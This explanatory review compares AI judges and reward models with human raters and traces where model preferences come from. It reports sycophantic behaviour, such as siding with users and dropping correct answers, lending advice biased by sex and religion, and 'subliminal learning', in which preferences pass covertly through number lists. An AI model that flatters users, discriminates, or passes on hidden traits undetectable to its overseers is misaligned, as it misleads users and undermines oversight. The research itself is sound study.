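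People and models can identify the same trait but weight it differently. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven human raters found answer A warmer and answer B more direct, as did all 21 models that found a difference. But the models favoured A by 15 to 6, while the people favoured B by 4 to 3. The case is little more than an illustration, because the human margin is a single vote and answer A was cut off in the source data.

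AI evaluators can also weigh refusals differently than people do. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) estimated how much a trait changes an answer's chance of winning when other traits stay the same. Fulfilling a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing it raised that chance by about four percentage points less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge than with people. Nobody overlooks a refusal, so this gap must come from how much importance Claude gives it. Other models were closer to people.

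Models also favor some traits that can't reflect merit. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between numbers below 1,000 without giving a purpose for the choice. The models chose the larger number 70% to 79% of the time. Given two baby names, they chose one that began with a vowel over one that didn't 60% to 76% of the time. The experiment had no human participants, so people may share these tastes.

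### Changing one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of surface cues using pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (agreement with the user's views) and vagueness (here, making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

To make a pair, GPT-4o answered a question and then rewrote its answer to amplify one feature. For example, it turned a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". GPT-4o then rewrote that version to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. Comparing the first rewrite with the original answer would have been unfair, because rewriting can change other things too, such as polish.

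Four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) evaluated the pairs. Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority verdict counted as the human preference. The researchers then calculated two rates:

skew = (1/N) × Σ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) × Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Here N is the number of pairs. For pair i, mᵢ is 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and hᵢ is the same for the human majority. Skew is how often the model prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. An ideal model would have zero miscalibration and the same skew as people, which need not be 50%.

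A model can match people's overall skew and still disagree with them on individual pairs. Suppose a model and the human majority each choose the jargon-heavy version in 50 pairs out of 100. If they choose it in opposite halves of the set, their skews are equal but they disagree on every pair. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem with opinions about code, where a model can learn the overall pattern of human opinion without learning what drives decisions in specific cases.

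Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, but the rate varied widely by feature. Reward models chose the version with more list formatting 89.5% of the time, but people liked it about as much, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. Reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, and people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. LLM judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time and people about 50%, while reward models were close to people on this feature.

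Reward models and people disagreed on more than half of the jargon pairs. They would have disagreed on 49% if they had chosen independently at the two rates above. A reward model's preference for a particular jargon-heavy answer was therefore no sign that people would like it too.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly the difference in a feature between two answers correlated with which one was chosen. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people, so the reward model tended to choose answers with more of a feature, while people had a slight tendency to choose those with less.

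The jargon result is good evidence that models respond to a surface cue, because the rewriting instructions changed the vocabulary and people who saw both versions usually preferred the plain one. The length result is less clear. In the paper's example, the longer version adds that exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day and that it reduces cortisol, a stress hormone. A model that prefers this version may be rewarding the extra information. A test that lengthened answers only by repetition would remove that explanation.

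The human verdicts on length are also noisy. The researchers scored agreement among three raters as 1 for a unanimous verdict and 2/3 for a two-to-one verdict. Agreement on length averaged 71.9%, below the 75% expected if raters chose at random. People's general lean against the longer version is therefore better established than the majority verdict on any one pair. Agreement on vagueness was 85.7%, but the researchers rated those pairs themselves because the questions required expertise, and they knew what the experiment was about.

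### Length in ordinary answers

Outside such experiments, longer answers often contain more content. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, collected human judgments on 2,205 pairs of ordinary model-written answers in seven languages and gave the same pairs to twelve LLM judges. The LLM judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time on average, compared with 60.2% for people.

People chose the longer answer 60% of the time in one study, where it was an ordinary answer, and 34% of the time in another, where a rewriter had stretched it. Models chose it at nearly the same rate in both, 65% and 60%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different questions and mostly different kinds of models, but it fits the idea that people reward what a longer answer contains, while models also reward the length itself.

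The judges' extra preference for longer answers varied with the difference in length and with the criterion. On overall quality, they favoured the longer answer no more than people did when the lengths differed by less than 25%, but 9.1 percentage points more when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. The gap between judges and people was 6.5 points for naturalness (how human-like an answer is) and only 1.4 points for relevance (how well it completes the request). If the judges were finding useful content that people had skimmed past, the gap should have been larger for relevance. In Hindi, however, the judges chose longer answers slightly less often than people did.

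Another result from PRIMEAPE is more compatible with the possibility that AI judges notice merits people overlook. The five best judges agreed with one another more than with people, at 0.46 against 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 8.9% of cases, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator gave a different one. In 57% of those cases, the annotator had recorded a tie, while the judges all preferred the same answer.

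Five judges could agree because they share a bias or because they all noticed a real difference that one person missed. Only one person labelled each pair, although someone then reviewed the label. Many of the ties concerned checkable traits, such as truthfulness, so independent fact-checkers could review the disputed pairs without knowing which answer the judges had chosen.

When an AI judge's verdict contradicted the human label, readers who saw only the judge's explanation could still identify its choice 87% of the time. A judge can therefore explain a verdict coherently even when people reject it, so the explanation alone would not show whether the judge or the human label is right. Researchers could still use the explanations to point out possible errors to the annotators, who would then judge the pair again.

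### Text written by models

Models also tend to favour text that a model wrote. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had models choose between two items, one described by a person and the other by a language model. Both descriptions were of the same product, scientific paper or film. On average, models chose the item with the model-written description more often than people did. The gap was especially wide for products described by GPT-4, which the five models chose 77% to 95% of the time and people chose 36% of the time.

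An earlier version of the paper, *AI-AI Bias* (2024), considers whether the models are "superhuman" shoppers that notice signs of quality that people miss. The experiment's design makes this unlikely for products, because GPT-4 first extracted the factual details from the human-written description and a model then wrote a new description from them. The new text should therefore have contained no facts that the old one lacked. The models were also prompted to choose a product, not the better-written text. Laurito and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a halo effect, in which the model's prose improves the judge's opinion of whatever it describes.

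They are less sure about papers. The style of an abstract may be a fair sample of the style of the whole paper. The research assistants who served as the human judges in that version also chose GPT-4's abstracts 60% of the time, so GPT-4 may simply have written better abstracts.

To isolate the effect of style, researchers could rewrite human descriptions in a model's style and vice versa, and have people check that the facts stayed the same. If the models' choices followed the style, testing whether style ever indicates a product's quality would require different products with known return rates or long-term reviews. If models are better than people at choosing products, their choices should predict these return rates or reviews more accurately than people's choices do.

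A preference for model-written text need not be a preference for one's own text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data from the 2025 paper, in which the same five models had both written the descriptions and chosen between them. The analysis splits the share of choices that went to the model-written text into several parts:

share(i, j) = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ × [i = j] + error

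Here μ is the average, aᵢ is how attractive writer i's text is to every chooser, and bⱼ is how strongly chooser j prefers model-written text in general. The term γ applies only when the writer and chooser are the same model, so it measures any extra preference a model has for its own text.

For products, models chose their own descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time, a difference (γ) of 1.3 percentage points. To test whether this could be chance, Żatuchin tried all 120 ways of deciding which chooser counted as "self" for each writer, and 29 gave a difference at least as large. Across products, papers and films, γ was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The study would very probably have detected a premium of five points, but could easily have missed one of two or three.

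Position bias can make a model appear to disfavor its own text. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 19.5 percentage points less often than other models' descriptions. But position determined its choice in 72% of the pairs that included its own descriptions, compared with 26% of the other pairs, which pulled its own text's share towards 50%. Among pairs where the order made no difference, Llama chose its own text 1.9 points more often than other models' text.

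PRIMEAPE did find self-preference. In nine of its twelve pairings of a judge with a related writer, the judge gave that writer an advantage of 5.2 to 11.0 points over what human annotators and unrelated judges would suggest. But models wrote both answers, so a general preference for model prose could not favour either one. The answers could also differ in content, whereas Laurito and colleagues' descriptions covered the same facts.

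Żatuchin points to an earlier experiment in which models seemed to favour passages they had written themselves. Those passages restated what the model already believed, so the experiment couldn't separate a preference for its own text from agreement with the content. Style also has some effect. Żatuchin cites research in which rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half. The remaining preference could reflect a belief shared by the judge and the writer. If that belief is true and people don't know it, the judge is right to reward it. Checking the disputed claims would show how often this happens.

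### Short stories

Fiction has no facts to check, and readers disagree about which stories are good. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared short stories by non-reasoning models with stories by reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Seven students of English or psychology read 60 pairs of stories. For each pair, they chose the better story overall and on each of five qualities: authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity.

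A judge made up of several language models scored each story on the same five qualities, and its preferred story was the one with the higher average score. The judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, while the students gave the reasoning model 55.2% of their votes. The third column of the table averages the students' choices on the five qualities, to match how the researchers calculated the judge's preference.

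| Reasoning model and its rival | Students' overall votes for the reasoning model | Students' average over five qualities | Pairs in which the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic reasoning) vs GPT-4o | 60.0% | 61.7% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) vs GPT-4o | 62.9% | 60.4% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 vs DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 52.0% | 95.0% |

Students tended to find DeepSeek-R1's stories more moving but less engaging than V3's. They preferred V3's overall, although the margin could be due to chance. Giving all five qualities equal weight raises R1's share by about nine points, so averaging the judge's scores explains only a small part of its disagreement with the students.

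Consistency may explain part of the rest. The judge scored reasoning models only 0.41 points higher on average on a five-point scale, but it did so regularly enough that it nearly always preferred them. The students' choices varied more. One chose the reasoning model 80% of the time and another 36.7%, and two students agreed on the better story only 51.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Models of each student's choices suggest that they weighted the five qualities differently, and their written comments suggest that they often noticed the same features but cared about different ones. These patterns are tentative because there were only seven readers, but they make it doubtful that there is a single human weighting for the judge to match.

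They also make it less likely that the students overlooked a merit that the judge could see. Sentence length is a surface cue that may explain part of the judge's preference. The judge gave stories with shorter sentences higher scores on most qualities, with a correlation of −0.70 between sentence length and engagement, and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But sentence length can't be the whole explanation, because the students also tended to vote for stories with shorter sentences, and the judge preferred R1 in 19 of 20 pairs even though the two DeepSeek models hardly differed in sentence length. Researchers could test how much of the GPT-5 result depends on this cue by splitting the long sentences in GPT-4o's stories without changing the plot, then asking both groups again.

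The judge had passed an earlier test, in which its scores correlated at 0.64 with average human ratings of 97 older stories, some by people and some by weaker models. Those stories varied more in quality, so a judge could do well by recognising the bad ones and still disagree with readers about which of two competent stories is better.

### Surplus proposals

In a study of product design, human experts seem to have noticed something that language models did not detect. For *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 148 teams of three students 40 minutes to develop product ideas. Some teams had an AI assistant while searching for ideas, and others had one only later, while choosing which ideas to develop. Four experts and ten language models then scored the proposals with the same rubric.

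The experts rated teams with early access to the assistant 0.59 standard deviations above those with late access, while the models rated the two groups almost equally (a difference of −0.08). The models' scores were not random, since they correlated at 0.61 with the experts' scores and, like the experts' scores, were higher for teams with the assistant than for teams without it.

Late-access teams submitted an average of 3.6 proposals, compared with 2.9 for early-access teams and 2.1 for teams without AI. Each additional proposal was associated with a drop of 0.179 points in the experts' score and 0.063 points in the models'. Accounting for the number of proposals reduced the gap between the expert and model panels only from 0.66 to 0.55 standard deviations, and also accounting for writing quality and the share of AI-written text reduced it to 0.46. Unlike the models, the experts found the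 late-access proposals less original and less suited to the task.

The experts may have marked down teams with more proposals because those teams had less time to develop each one, not because the experts disliked long lists. Their instructions were to judge each proposal on its merits, and a team's score was the average over its proposals. If the proposals were weaker, the models failed to detect it. If the models also gave credit for a long list, they were relying on a surface cue. Having both panels score the proposals one at a time, without seeing how many the team had submitted, would remove any direct effect of the number. Sales or customer tests would help check the experts' scores, since the experts agreed only modestly with one another.

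Small differences in weight can change the result of a comparison. The experts' original scores did not differ detectably between late-access teams and teams without AI, but adding 0.1 points per proposal to those scores put the late-access teams clearly ahead.

### Judgements of people

Models also help judge people, for example when a bank asks one how much to lend. *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) compared five models with 1,000 human participants in five scenarios. Each scenario described a person as high or low in competence, benevolence (goodwill towards others) and integrity. The participants and models rated these traits and then decided how much to trust the person, for example by choosing how much to lend or how many hours to leave children with a babysitter.

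In the senior manager scenario, integrity correlated most strongly with trust for people and for all five models. Lerman and Dover then estimated each trait's effect with the other two held constant. For people, integrity was still by far the strongest predictor of trust, competence had a moderate effect, and benevolence had no statistically significant effect. For the models, nearly all the effects were positive and significant, including those of benevolence.

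The simple correlations show that people do take a manager's kindness into account. The table gives each trait's correlation with trust, for people and for GPT-5.

| Scenario | People: competence | People: benevolence | People: integrity | GPT-5: competence | GPT-5: benevolence | GPT-5: integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior manager | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Business loan | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
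| Donation | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Trip instructor | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Babysitter | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

In the manager scenario, benevolence was more closely related to trust for people than for GPT-5. But it had no separate effect in the human data, because people's ratings of the three traits rose and fell together. Someone who seemed honest also seemed kind, so benevolence explained little more about trust once the analysis accounted for integrity. The models' ratings of the traits were less closely correlated. The models also produced far more data, 43,200 simulated judgements in all, so much smaller effects could reach statistical significance.

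People also noticed benevolence, rating it 1.49 points higher when the manager was described as kind rather than unkind. The models' ratings differed by 3.29 points, and the models also reacted more than twice as strongly as people to the other two traits. The manager scenario therefore shows models responding more sharply to each description and people forming a more general impression, but it is weak evidence that models and people value kindness differently.

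The ordering also changes with the scenario. People's trust in the babysitter and the trip instructor was related slightly more closely to competence than to integrity. In the donation scenario, none of the three traits predicted how much people gave. In the loan scenario, most models offered less to kinder applicants when the other traits were held constant. The estimated reduction was larger for people, but too uncertain to rely on.

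In the two scenarios about money, the models also responded to traits that nothing in the descriptions made relevant. Most of them recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to an otherwise identical woman, and Jewish applicants received about $2,000 to $14,000 more, depending on the model. These effects were weaker and less consistent in people, though the smaller human sample would also make them harder to detect. In the manager scenario, most models showed little such bias.

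Loans are the easiest of these decisions to check. A lender could remove names and demographic details from old applications, have people and models rate each applicant's competence, benevolence and integrity, and compare the ratings with repayment records. If benevolence predicted repayment better than people's decisions implied, people would have been giving it too little weight. A model that lent more to applicants described as kind would be following a surface cue if benevolence did not predict repayment at all.

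## Where the differences come from

A reward model that favours jargon, or an LLM judge that prefers short sentences, acquired that preference in training. The base model may have picked it up from the text it first learned to predict, or the model may have learned it later from people's comparisons of answers. The preference may also have come from training data in which no reader could detect it.

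These explanations predict different things. If pretraining text matters most, models with the same base should have similar preferences however developers post-train them. If human feedback matters most, the same feedback should give models with different bases similar preferences. If hidden signals matter, a model should pick up another model's preferences by training on its output, even when that output is unrelated to those preferences.

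### "Freedom" and "Love"

Christian and colleagues tested the first prediction on reward models. A reward model can score any text, so a researcher can submit every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and rank the scores. Unlike sampling, which can miss high-scoring answers, this search finds them all, but it is practical only for very short answers. In earlier work, the group had compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

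The difference was measured with two word lists from psychology, one of agency words, which concern a person's own goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and one of communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). Ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, scored these words as answers to 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

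On the "best" questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the "worst" questions, the pattern reversed. This suggests a difference in values, because a general bias toward certain words would have raised their rank on both kinds of question. The difference was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens (3.7 against 2.3 on average), while the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

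The results were less consistent for a second list of words, which covered five moral themes. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. But the difference clearly reversed on the "worst" questions only for care. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, it was in the same direction on both kinds of question, so it may have little to do with what the models value.

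### The reward that would turn one model into another

The same split between agency and communion appears in the probabilities that both the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to the words, before anyone turns the models into reward models.

Christian and colleagues also found a way to express the difference between two language models as a reward. In RLHF, developers look for new answer probabilities p₂ that earn a high reward r without moving far from the old probabilities p₁. They maximise

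average reward − β × Σ p₂(y) ln(p₂(y) / p₁(y))

where the sum runs over all answers y and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The best solution is

p₂(y) = p₁(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = c + β ln(p₂(y) / p₁(y))

The constant c equals β ln Z and is the same for every answer to a given question. The formula works for any two models that give every answer some probability, even if nobody trained one into the other. It gives the implicit reward, the reward that would have turned the first model into the second.

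In practice, the raw formula mostly highlights junk. Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" 5% of the time and Llama 50% of the time. With β = 1 and c left out, the implicit reward for "Freedom" is ln 10, or 2.3. Now take a meaningless token with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama. Its implicit reward is 13.8, although neither model would ever write it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

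weighted score = ½ (p₁ + p₂) × ln(p₂ / p₁)

"Freedom" now scores 0.63 and the junk token about 0.000007. To check the method, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty", and compared it with the original. The weighted score recovered those words better than most of the alternatives they tried. Another advantage is that swapping the two models changes only the score's sign.

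With Gemma 2 2B as the first model and Llama 3.2 3B as the second, "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,500 tokens. "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The gap tended to grow with model size, but larger models may put more probability on their top answer, which by itself raises a weighted score.

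### Whether more feedback removes the difference

Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models from the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with identical settings and data within each pair. They trained one pair on Skywork, a collection of about 77,000 human and synthetic preferences, and other pairs on 13,000 to 106,000 preferences from another collection, Unified Feedback.

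In the Skywork runs, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the start. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and lowered them for words like "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and lowered them for "accuracy". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained. The amount of data mattered more than its source, which made little difference, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to overcome the difference between Gemma and Llama.

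That figure does not hold for all reward models. One built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even further towards communion than the Gemma-based one, and its gap from the Llama-based one remained after the largest training run. Another developer's Gemma and Llama reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preferences. That developer's training method was designed to preserve the base model's language abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

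These runs show that feedback can leave a base model's leanings partly intact. The pretraining text may not have caused those leanings, because Gemma and Llama also differ in size, architecture and training procedure. To isolate the text's effect, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different text.

### Swapping the post-training data

In post-training, models usually learn to imitate example answers before they are trained on human comparisons. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of example answers and on the other's. They repeated every combination three times with different random seeds and measured 32 evaluative tendencies usually called cognitive biases.

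Models with different bases were on average 12% further apart in their patterns of bias than models with the same base. Models with different example answers were only 4% further apart than models with the same ones. The base mattered more, although both effects were modest.

One of the 32 tendencies is to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. On a scale from −1 to 1, both base models scored close to zero. After each was trained on its usual example answers, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the examples, most T5-based models stayed positive and most OLMo-based models stayed negative. A base model can influence a tendency it doesn't yet show, so a base model's near-zero score is weak evidence that the tendency came from post-training.

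In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), Murthy, Zhao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about polite speech. They asked models what to tell someone whose cake deserves one star, then estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. They tried all eight combinations of two starting models, two feedback datasets and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, but the starting model had a more lasting effect than the feedback or the method. But both starting models were already chat models, so their influence includes the effects of earlier post-training.

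### Flattery before and after human comparisons

People usually attribute AI models' flattery to human feedback. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this with three open models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. The table shows averages across the three models. For two of them, the final stage added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

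| What the model does | Base model | After example answers | After comparisons | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

The comparisons increased flattery in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increases came from the example answers. One model, OLMo 3, went from siding with the user 82% of the time to 94% during the last training stage, which rewarded checkable answers.

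This doesn't fully rule out human feedback as a source. Developers often train new models on example answers from older chatbots, and human raters may have taught those chatbots to flatter. A new model could then learn the preference from those answers.

The base models' high scores are also in dispute. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), Gupta, Zhang and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as a user's remark that C is the answer. They counted how often a model switched from the right answer to the suggested one. Llama's chat version switched about 5,950 times and its base version 11 times. Three other base models also switched rarely. But Qwen's base version switched more often than its chat version, perhaps because its pretraining text included output from chat models.

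The two studies tested base models differently. Yang and colleagues let the model write freely, removed incoherent replies and then argued with it, while Gupta and colleagues read its answer from a single letter. A base model has not learned to respond to a user's remarks, so it may ignore a cue in one format and continue an argument in the other. Both results are consistent with post-training bringing out flattery, but neither shows that human comparisons are the main cause.

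### Why comparisons may change so little

Comparisons can teach a model only how the chosen answer differs from the rejected one. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances that Llama and Qwen models took on subjects such as immigration. Training on example answers set these stances early. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. Training it instead on Alpaca, a collection of synthetic examples, raised that share by one point and raised support for immigration by 15 points.

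Later training on standard comparisons usually changed the model's stances little, because the chosen and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs with clearly opposed values, training on them did reshape the model's stances. The small effect of human feedback is therefore partly due to the comparisons developers use.

When the data does contain a contrast, training can exaggerate it, so a modest imbalance in human-labelled data can become a strong preference. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers and varied the share that matched one of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. When 70% of the answers matched one group, the models tended to side with that group more than 70% of the time on the same questions. Letting the models reason before answering brought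 their answers closer to the original proportions.

The order of training matters too. A second round of training on example answers with a roughly even mix of opinions removed a model's existing lean. But training a strongly partisan model on evenly mixed comparisons barely changed its lean, and correcting it took a clear majority of opposing opinions.

### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

Developers can also reward a trait by accident. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users who selected a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of those mentioning goblins.

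OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a reward for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. Use of these words also grew at nearly the same rate in answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thinks the reward made the words more common, and later training on the model's own outputs reinforced them. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins even more than its predecessor, and its example answers contained many of them.

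This preference came from an ordinary reward and ordinary imitation, though nobody had set out to train it. OpenAI could find it by searching for a word, but some preferences can pass between models without producing a word to search for.

### Learning a preference from numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. After removing any output that referred to the animal, they trained a "student" on the numbers. The student began as a copy of the same model, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's. To measure how much of the change came from training on numbers alone, the researchers also trained a control student on numbers from a model without the instruction. The effect also appeared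 when the teacher wrote code or chains of reasoning.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists per teacher. In the most striking case, a Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. For the animal preferences, a simple classifier that tried to tell a teacher's lists from control lists scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5. People reading the lists would presumably not be able to tell them apart either.

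The effect varied by animal and model. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that loved those animals. Gemma showed a weaker effect, and Ministral showed almost none. Chess moves also carried preferences, but less strongly than numbers. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the finding to models that process images, again with large differences between animals and models.

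### Why a shared base helps

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the weights that teacher and student start from. In a simplified version of the argument, both begin with the same weights and further training changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ. Let J describe how a model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One step of gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

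Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. If the two models start from different weights, J differs between them and the guarantee disappears.

In the number experiments, however, the teacher is usually the same model as the untrained student, with a different prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that such a prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the network's internal activity, and that training on the numbers installs a similar vector in the student. Undoing the student's change along that vector removed more than half of its new preference. For four animals, including giraffes and frogs, adding the teacher's vector directly to the original model did not make it favour the animal, and students did not pick up those preferences either.

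Later experiments show that a shared base helps a great deal but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student models had in common. The first three rows of the table use versions of a small model called Pythia.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
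|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, pretraining text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast between larger models. After training on the same million lists from a Qwen teacher that preferred cats, Qwen students named cats in 57% to 80% of answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent.

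The way the student is trained also matters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the network and leaves the original weights unchanged, but not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. With a medium-sized add-on, a student named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the original 8.9%. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in Pythia when training all the weights, so LoRA is not essential in every model.

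They also tested a method in which the student writes ordinary text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives each possible next token. The preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. But the teacher's probabilities include animal names even when the text contains none, and removing those names from training sharply reduced the effect.

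### How much each explanation covers

The base model is the best-supported source of broad leanings, such as those towards freedom or love. It might also explain why models avoid tedious tasks and seek out leisurely ones, but this is still a guess.

Human comparisons explain some flattery, but they are unlikely to cause an aversion to tedious work that users want done. Example answers and accidental rewards explain more of the differences, as the goblins show, and both can spread a trait well beyond the setting where developers rewarded it.

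Hidden signals in training data could carry a preference from one version of a company's model to the next. Liu and colleagues found that student models picked up their teacher models' political and religious leanings even when the training data contained no opinion questions. However, preferences passed through number sequences transfer only weakly between model families, so hidden signals are a poor explanation for tastes that models from ten providers share. Hidden signals also explain only how a preference spreads, because the first teacher must have acquired it some other way.

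### Crossing base models with post-training

To work out the shares, researchers could extend the swap that Itzhak and colleagues made. They would pretrain several otherwise identical base models on different text, give each base every post-training recipe, and repeat each combination with several random seeds. They would then measure one preference in every model, such as how much more it likes leisure questions than troubleshooting:

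preference(i, j) = average + base i + recipe j + interaction(i, j) + noise

Suppose one base model favours leisure questions by 300 Elo points with the first training recipe and 340 with the second, while another favours them by 100 and 140 respectively. Changing the base model shifts the preference by 200 points and changing the recipe shifts it by 40, so the base model accounts for most of the variation. If the second recipe instead strengthened the preference in one base model and weakened it in the other, the interaction would be large, and the variation could not be divided between base model and recipe.

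The recipes should separate example answers from human comparisons. Some should take their examples from people, and others from models with and without the preference. Using some teachers that share the student's base model and some that don't would help distinguish hidden signals from ordinary imitation. Researchers should also test each model before post-training by measuring the probabilities it gives to possible answers, since a base model may not follow an instruction to choose one.

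The shares would still depend on the range of text and feedback in the experiment. If every recipe used comparisons between responses that reflect the same values, human feedback would appear to contribute almost nothing, even if it could have a large effect with different data.

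## Whether human values can be inferred from human choices

The comparisons that developers use in post-training often contain little contrast in values, which is one reason they change models so little. Richer data would help only if a machine could infer people's values from their choices. Several mathematical results show that the same choices can fit very different values, even when the observer has unlimited data. Supporters of value learning think machines can still infer values well enough to be useful.

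### Working backwards from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each thing that can happen, and the machine looks for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out some of the first methods for this in their 2000 paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

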